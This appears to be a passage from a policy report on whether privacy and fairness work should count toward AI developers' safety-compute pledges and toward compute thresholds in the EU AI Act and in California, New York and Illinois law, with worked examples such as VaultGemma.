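If a point of privacy harm counts as much as a point of loss-of-control harm, the developer chooses monitoring and the privacy measure and avoids 24 points of harm. If leaks don't count as safety harm, it chooses monitoring and the extra tests. The choice changes when a point of privacy harm counts half as much as a point of loss-of-control harm. Setting a single safety budget requires a relative weight like this, and developers don't publish one.

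Redwood Research thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. The first agrees with safety advocates about the risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. The second cares less about the risks but will make concessions up to some fixed cost. For example, employees might threaten to quit unless the company does more. If they choose the concessions, they'll ask for whatever reduces risk most at that cost.

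The model fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the developer's, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then does what satisfies them, and a measure's chances of being adopted depend on how easy it is to explain and check and on who happens to like it. Redwood Research thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the simple ones.

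Companies often do privacy and fairness work because regulators or buyers require it. The EU's privacy law and the US order on "woke AI" reward measures that a regulator or purchasing officer can recognise, which may not be the ones that prevent the most harm per unit of compute. A company under this pressure may not have a shared budget that privacy and alignment researchers compete for. Its legal team may get what the law requires, while its safety team negotiates for the rest. Moving compute out of privacy would then not help alignment.

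A legal limit on total risk would make the model apply again, because the developer could meet it in the cheapest way. Redwood Research doubts that governments will set useful limits of this kind for AI takeover. Such a limit is easier to set for privacy, because a rule could cap ε for a given kind of data and let the developer choose the method. An auditor would still have to check that the training code keeps ε under the cap.

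### A 10% pledge and a 6-unit privacy measure

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and has promised 10% of it to safety. It uses 4 units for monitoring and 6 for extra tests, then adopts the 6-unit privacy measure.

| Treatment of the privacy measure | Privacy | Other safety work | Everything else | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% safety |
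| Inside the pledge | 6 | 4 | 90 | 10% safety |
| Outside the pledge | 6 | 10 | 84 | 10% safety |
| On a separate line | 6 | 10 | 84 | 10% safety, 6% privacy |

Other safety work within the pledge falls by 60% while the published figure stays the same, so nobody outside can tell that the extra tests have disappeared. The developer would have to raise its pledge to 16% to keep them, and even then it could later move compute from tests to privacy without breaking the pledge.

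If the 6 units fall outside the pledge, they come from capability research or from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the racing model described earlier, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute. If capability research starts with 50 units, as in the racing model, taking 6 of them would slow it by about 6%. Customers would keep their share but get better models later.

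Taking the units from customers instead keeps research on schedule. Gan finds this cheaper than taking them from research if customers could use most of the compute that the end of capability research would free. But taking them from research becomes cheaper if research already uses more than about 64% of compute, and Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% is used for something other than serving paying customers. The comparison is loose because that 73% isn't all capability research.

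The model also shows what other safety work might be worth. In its main scenario, diverting compute from customers to safety, with more diverted early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. The danger in the model is loss of human control, so compute used to keep addresses private would not lower that probability.

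Reporting privacy on a separate line divides the compute the same way as leaving it outside the pledge. The treatments differ when the developer wants 5 more units for a training run. If privacy is outside the pledge, the developer can cut it from 6 units to 1 and still publish 10%. If privacy has its own line, the developer can make the same cut, but its next report will show privacy falling from 6% to 1%. If privacy counts toward the pledge, the cut frees no compute for training, because the developer would have to spend the 5 units on other safety work to stay at 10%.

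### Meeting a pledge with work already under way

The main objection to counting privacy and fairness is that a developer could keep its pledge without doing anything new. Suppose the developer was already running the privacy measure and spending only 4 units on other safety work. A new 10% pledge would change nothing if privacy counts, but would require 6 more units of other safety work if it doesn't.

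*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on AI safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability and training compute. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, a related problem that researchers call safetywashing. The paper proposes defining safety research by goals that are measurably distinct from general gains in capability.

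Under that definition, removing duplicate text that the developer wanted to remove anyway would not count. Differential privacy would clearly count because it makes models weaker, and so would a bias test that leaves the model unchanged. But meeting the definition isn't enough for a pledge about loss of control, because differential privacy has little to do with that danger. A pledge also needs to require that the work address the harm the pledge names and go beyond what the law or the developer's earlier practice already required.

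The size of the loophole depends on whether a pledge is measured in compute, staff or money. In the earlier example, fifty rounds of bias training used compute equal to 5.5% of pretraining. If final runs take a tenth of all R&D compute, that is about 0.55% of the total, or only about a twentieth of a 10% compute pledge. Labelling, legal review and privacy engineering could fill far more of a pledge measured in staff or money. The objection is therefore strongest for DP at large scale and for headcounts like Anthropic's 150.

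### Whether leaving them out makes them easy to cut

The opposite worry is that managers protect what they have promised in public and cut the rest. The example supports this, since the developer could drop the privacy measure unseen only when it was counted outside the safety budget.

OpenAI's experience weakens the point, though. Its Superalignment team had a public promise behind it and still couldn't get chips. Counting privacy towards a vague pledge might protect it no better, while making it easy for managers to say they had kept their word.

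Regulators and business customers also push for privacy and fairness in a way they don't for alignment research. The privacy and fairness work most at risk is whatever they don't ask for, such as DP training that protects strangers named in web text. A pledge could help protect that work, but it should be specific to privacy or fairness rather than part of a shared safety budget. Redwood Research worries that pressure for safety can end up directing resources to unrelated problems, and people who care most about losing control of AI would probably see a shared budget that way.

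### Reporting each on its own line

Itemised reports address both objections better than a rule for or against counting privacy work in safety budgets. They let the public see whether a developer is filling its safety figure with privacy work, and whether it is cutting that work.

The most detailed template, from Dean and Larsen, doesn't yet count privacy and fairness separately. They classify compute as capabilities spending if the work has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. This strict rule leaves little room for safetywashing, but it splits privacy and fairness work between categories. They list data filtering as capabilities work, so a filter for personal data would go there, while a bias test would probably fall under other R&D. In their example disclosure, capabilities R&D takes 64% of compute, other R&D 4%, and classifiers that detect misuse another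 4%.

A developer could keep the existing categories and add "of which privacy" and "of which fairness" under each. It should mark which spending the law requires, give a range for joint costs, and report staff in the same way. Anthropic's 150 engineers would appear as three numbers, plus a fourth for people whose work served more than one purpose.

Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute. A fairness project that used 1% of non-capabilities compute would have a 26% chance of appearing in any one report. With a report every two weeks, it would almost certainly appear within a year. This would give outsiders some check on work too small to show up in the totals.

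The smallest budget lines would still be too small to distinguish from the audit error described earlier, and publishing a budget line doesn't oblige a developer to maintain that level of spending. Reporting compute can also reward waste, because a developer with slow DP software would appear to contribute more than one whose efficient code gives the same privacy. Each budget line therefore needs to be published with a result, such as the value of ε and what counts as a record, or the bias scores before and after the work.

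## Counting overhead towards regulatory compute thresholds

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models used more than a set amount of training compute. If privacy and fairness measures count towards that amount, a developer could cross the threshold by protecting people's privacy, without making its model more capable. Fairness work usually uses too little compute to cause this. Differential privacy (DP) can multiply a model's compute, and the rules for counting that extra compute have gaps.

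### Why laws use compute

Regulators want to find the most dangerous models without burdening every small company that trains a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, quote Heim and Koessler on why compute is a useful first filter. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can quantify it and know it early, and outsiders can verify it.

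The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission favours compute as a metric because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It also calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

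### The thresholds in force

The EU has two training-compute thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

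California, New York and Illinois all use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of California's law and of New York's amended RAISE Act.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Compute that counts |
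|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | more than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | compute that directly feeds parameter updates |
| EU, systemic risk | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | also risk assessment, model evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity | all compute that contributed to capabilities |
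| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | transparency and incident reports, and a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
| New York RAISE Act | same template as California | safety and transparency duties | same template as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10²⁶ operations | similar duties, plus annual independent audits of large developers | original run and material modifications |

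Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes which compute counts towards the threshold, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the state's audit requirement the first of its kind in the US.

EU and state laws cover different harms. California's law concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so it covers privacy violations and discrimination if the harm is large enough.

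The EU numbers have not changed despite several attempts to change them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that France and Germany wanted a higher systemic-risk threshold, and that the European Commission could change it without reopening the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, although he expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission's online FAQ still gave both numbers that month.

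In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 10²³ as the current indicative threshold. It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the threshold is the one in the Commission's July 2025 text.

### Three ways to count

A threshold needs a rule for what goes into the total. Apart from the Commission's guidelines, the most detailed proposals come from Casper and colleagues and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* treats compute as a temporary stand-in for capability. Casper and colleagues are more worried about developers gaming the count, and propose seven principles:

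1. Count all the compute and money that the developer spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out what went into free, openly available resources that already existed.
3. Leave out activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society, if they don't also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
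6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly.

The three rules differ most on work that leaves no direct trace in the finished model.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing values to save memory | out | out | in |
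| Discarded versions | out if people only learned lessons from them | out | in |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | out | out, as Casper and colleagues read it | in |
| Generating private synthetic data | in, for the 10²⁵ test | silent | in |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | out | silent | in, unless done only to reduce societal risk |
| Work done only to reduce risk | no exemption | silent | out |
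| Tolerance for error | 30% | approximations that change the total by less than 5% | reasonable estimates, with a margin for regulators to set |

To save memory, a developer can throw away intermediate results during training and recompute them when needed. The Forum doesn't count these extra operations because they don't make the model any better. The same reasoning would seem to exclude the noise in DP training, which adds operations and makes the model worse, but the Forum doesn't mention privacy, fairness or safety work.

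Casper and colleagues count recomputation because chips actually perform it, and because each exclusion gives developers a way to hide compute. Their main example is distillation. They say DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, while its widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training R1. By their account, the Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train teacher models. The final version excludes it.

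### Five protective activities under each rule

| Activity | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP training run | in | in, but silent on clipping and noise | in, but unclear whether the overhead alone could be exempt |
| Filtering personal data | out of the 10²³ test, silent for 10²⁵ | silent | exempt if done only to reduce risk |
| Bias-reducing fine-tuning | in | presumably in | exempt only if it adds no capability |
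| Fairness evaluation | out | silent | exempt if done only to reduce risk |
| Safety fine-tuning | in | presumably in | exempt only if it adds no capability |

DP training is the hardest case. All its passes over the data feed parameter updates, so the Commission counts them, including the repeated passes that a private model needs and an ordinary one might not. But the Commission lets developers choose between two methods, and these can disagree about the same private run. One is the formula C = 6ND used throughout the earlier calculations. The other works from the hardware:

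C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

If the DP software clips gradients with a full second backward pass, and that pass counts, the true figure is about two-thirds above the formula's estimate, well outside the Commission's 30% margin. The pass probably should count, because it helps determine the update. The hardware method can instead overestimate compute. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that chips run at 50% of their peak. If private training takes 33% to 61% longer because the chips run less efficiently, a developer that still assumes 50% will raise its estimate by the same proportion, even though the number of operations has hardly changed.

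Casper and colleagues' exemption doesn't settle whether the overhead of a DP run counts either. It covers an "activity", and a DP run is a single activity that both trains the model and protects privacy. The run as a whole adds capability, so it counts. A developer might argue that the clipping and the extra passes are separate activities, but the principle includes no rule for dividing a run. It is also unclear whether a leak of someone's address is a risk "to society". Their examples of exempt work are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks.

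Filtering is simpler because it uses so little compute. In the example worked out earlier, the filter for a 27-billion-parameter model used 0.12% as much compute as training. Casper and colleagues would count data curation by default but exempt a filter that only protects people, by analogy with the filter for abuse material. A filter that also removes spam would count.

The rules give different totals for the same bias-reducing fine-tuning job. The hypothetical round of bias training described earlier for the Noor model used ten operations per parameter per token: two to generate the answers, two for a judge model to read them and six to train on them.

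- Under the Commission's 10²³ test, only the six training operations clearly count, or 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
- Under its 10²⁵ test, generating private synthetic data counts too, which makes 1.04 × 10¹⁹.
- If running the judge also counts, the total is 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train such helper models but doesn't mention running them.

If the developer tried 50 versions and kept one, the Commission and the Forum would normally leave out most of the other 49. Casper and colleagues would count all 50 unless the developer could show that the work only reduced risk.

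The Commission counts all training that changes the model's parameters, including safety fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues exempt training a model to refuse to help with crimes, but they would presumably count the feedback training behind InstructGPT because it also made the model more useful.

The state laws are clearer. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute count includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", with no exception for protective work. DP runs, bias training and safety training therefore all count in California. The definition doesn't mention filtering or evaluation.

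### VaultGemma and the 10²³ line

Differential privacy can raise a model's training compute above a regulatory threshold. VaultGemma's training compute exceeded the Commission's indicative threshold, but one ordinary pass over the same text would have stayed below it.

| Training run | Compute | Side of 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma as trained | 3.2 × 10²³ | above |
| Same model size, one pass over the same text, no DP | 7.8 × 10²² | below |
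| Gemma 3 1B, without its teacher | 1.2 × 10²² | below |
| Gemma 3 1B, with the teacher reading every token once | about 1.2 × 10²³ | above |

Gemma 3 1B is the more capable model, but it may be the one that falls below the 10²³ threshold, depending on how much of its distillation teacher's compute counts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher but doesn't make clear whether the compute used to run one counts. The figure for the teacher is also a guess, because it assumes a 27-billion-parameter model.

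The one-pass run is close enough to the threshold for the error margin to matter. If a developer estimated 7.8 × 10²² FLOP and the true figure was 30% higher, the run would have used 1.01 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold.

The choice of threshold matters even more. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP. All four totals in the table would have exceeded that threshold, so DP would have made no difference. The Commission raised the number because some of its reference models came from academic and non-profit groups, which it decided were not typical of the developers it wanted to cover.

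VaultGemma's training compute is not unusual for its size, either. The Commission lists eight widely used models with roughly 4 billion parameters or fewer, and six of them used more than 10²³ FLOP. One model with a billion parameters used about 6.5 × 10²³, twice as much as VaultGemma. Commercial developers already train small models on so much text that many exceed 10²³ FLOP without any privacy protection.

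Crossing 10²³ FLOP obliges a developer to write documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Openly licensed models can be exempt from some of the documentation if they meet the Commission's conditions. The EU's AI Office has begun to enforce these duties. On 29 August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Complying is minor work for a company the size of Google, but it would be a larger burden for a hospital group or a university spin-off that trained a small private model on patient records, though such a model might be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

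The Commission also doesn't count a model above the compute threshold as general-purpose if it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. VaultGemma scores about as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, so Google could argue that its model isn't general-purpose.

### The case for an exemption

The argument for exempting protective compute is that counting it can subject developers to extra duties even though it doesn't make their models more capable. Counting it may also discourage protection, which is the reason Casper and colleagues give for their third principle.

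The hypothetical developer below plans to train a model with close to 10²⁵ FLOP. Figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The discarded attempts were unrelated to privacy or fairness measures.

| Activity | Actual compute | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| General post-training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bias-reducing fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
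| Safety fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Recomputation to save memory | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Discarded post-training attempts | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Safety and fairness tests | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13.0 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 12.4 |

Under the Commission's rule, the developer exceeds the threshold at 10.3. If it dropped both kinds of protective fine-tuning, it would be at 9.9 and would avoid the systemic-risk presumption. An exemption should remove this perverse incentive to drop protections.

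The incentive is weaker than it looks, though, because the developer could also get to 9.9 by cutting pretraining by about 4%. Most developers would rather do that than release a model that insults its users or helps criminals. A threshold penalises all counted compute equally, so it discourages protection only when protection is the compute the developer values least. That may well be true of compute spent protecting the privacy of people who will never be the developer's customers.

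Casper and colleagues' rule gives the higher total, even with the exemption, because it counts recomputation and discarded attempts. If a legislature adopted only their third principle and kept the Commission's other exclusions, the developer's total would be 9.9 and fall below the threshold, but they intended the principles to work as a set.

### Loopholes, joint purposes and audits

If protective compute is exempt, developers near a threshold will want to apply the label generously. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need to relabel just under 17% of its compute as protective to get down to the threshold. Much of its post-training probably makes the model both safer and more useful, so the joint-cost problem arises here too. Under the rule Casper and colleagues propose, work that also improves capability counts in full, and the developer has to justify each exemption in writing.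 This strict rule would also deny the exemption to much ordinary bias training.

A DP exemption could also be abused if it covered all the extra compute in a run, whatever the privacy budget. A developer could add so little noise that ε ran into the thousands, then make four passes over its data and claim three of them as privacy overhead. With almost no noise, those three passes would be ordinary training and might well improve the model. A safe exemption would need a maximum ε and a rule for what counts as a record.

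Exempting overhead would also require a baseline. VaultGemma's exempt overhead would be about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP measured against one pass over the same data, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP measured against Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma would fall below the threshold with either baseline, but the choice could determine whether a larger model does.

Someone would have to check all this. For each activity, from data curation to testing, Casper and colleagues want the developer to report:

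- what the activity was and what it was for
- whether it relied on open resources
- whether its sole purpose was to reduce risk
- which figures are estimates, and why
- how the developer calculated the cost and compute
- the final amounts

They acknowledge that such reports add to the regulatory burden and could expose sensitive information. Regulators may also lack the staff to check them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, which warns that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. Until the EU can verify a developer's total compute, it can hardly verify how much of it went to protective measures.

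California has written similar concerns into SB 53. From 2027, a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple coverage is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. An exemption for protective work does badly on all three criteria, since developers often settle the details of post-training only after pretraining has begun.

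Illinois's annual audits might make an exemption more practical, because an independent auditor will already be visiting each large developer. However, the auditors check compliance with the law, which has no such exemption.

### An exception that already exists

A developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP can already argue, when notifying the Commission, that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The developer may present evidence, such as benchmark scores, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so the capabilities a model must match should rise as frontier models improve.

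The developer of a private model would have a strong case for leaving the class, because DP makes models less capable for a given amount of compute. The developer would have to argue from the model's weakness rather than its privacy, because the Commission does not accept protective measures as grounds for leaving the class. It reasons that the risk still exists and the developer still has to manage it. The measures can count towards the developer's duty to reduce that risk.

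A developer that takes this route carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a large DP overhead would weaken the developer's case even though it had not made the model more capable. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no comparable exception.

Even so, counting the compute and letting developers contest the result is better than a general exemption. EU rules already exclude evaluations, filtering uses very little compute, and the fine-tuning that would benefit is too small to justify another category of claims to audit. The Commission could fix the DP problem more simply by disregarding documented privacy overhead when it judges how far a model exceeds the threshold, provided the developer reports ε.

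### How often the overhead decides

An overhead changes the legal result only for models that would otherwise have ended just below the threshold. If T is the threshold and t the overhead, those are the models whose compute without the measure lies between T ÷ (1 + t) and T. For the EU's 10²⁵ line:

| Overhead | Range of compute where the overhead decides |
|---|---|
| 0.11% (one round of bias training for Noor) | 9.99 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
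| 5.5% (fifty rounds, if all of them counted) | 9.5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2,550% (VaultGemma against Gemma 3 1B) | 3.8 × 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first three ranges are all narrower than the Commission's 30% margin. A developer whose largest runs grow fivefold a year would pass through the 10% range in 22 days. The last range is wide, but no developer has published a differentially private training run close to 10²⁵ FLOP.

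Whether overhead counts hardly matters for models far above the thresholds. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to exempt 98% of its compute to get below the EU's threshold and 80% to get below the states' threshold. No plausible amount of privacy or fairness work would use nearly that much, unless the model itself was trained with DP. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so whether a second, borderline model crosses the threshold would affect only the duties that attach to that model.

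Under a separate EU test, the European Commission treats companies that adapt another developer's model as providers of a general-purpose model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Bias training and DP fine-tuning, at a few percent of that compute or less, would normally stay far below the threshold.

The EU's lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, covers more models. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be. Small private models are most likely to fall near this threshold, where the duties are light.

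### Capability tests, cost thresholds and a higher line

Testing what a model can do would avoid the problem, because a test result doesn't depend on how much compute went into privacy. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capability and sees compute as one of several possible triggers for testing a model. The European Commission can add benchmarks to the systemic-risk criteria by itself. But a developer can't test a model before training it, and the EU wants notice as soon as a developer can foresee crossing the threshold. Test scores are also easier to dispute than a compute total, and a developer might have reason to make its model score badly.

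Using compute thresholds and test results in sequence would keep most of the advantages of both. Compute would determine which models regulators test, and the results would determine which duties apply. If the overhead of privacy measures pushed a model over the compute threshold, the model would then have to go through a round of tests.

Cost thresholds would often burden protective work more than FLOP thresholds. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would cover any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations or whose compute cost more than $100 million. At the prices and utilisation Denain and Wu assume, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $120 million to $560 million, so the cost limit would apply first, at between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If clipping made chips run 40% longer without adding operations, only a cost threshold would count the extra time. If the limit covered all development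 costs, as Casper and colleagues suggest, it would also include human labels for bias training, which use no compute.

Casper and colleagues recommend limits on both cost and compute because a developer who avoids one may still exceed the other. Human-written text, for example, is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated text is cheap but uses a lot. Using both limits makes evasion harder, but it also means protective work can push a model over either one.

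Raising the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, as France and Germany wanted, would reduce the number of models covered but leave the counting problem the same size in relative terms. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a 10% overhead would decide whether the threshold covers models that use between 9.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP before the overhead is counted. Private models would be further from the threshold, since a developer would need ten times as much compute to reach it.
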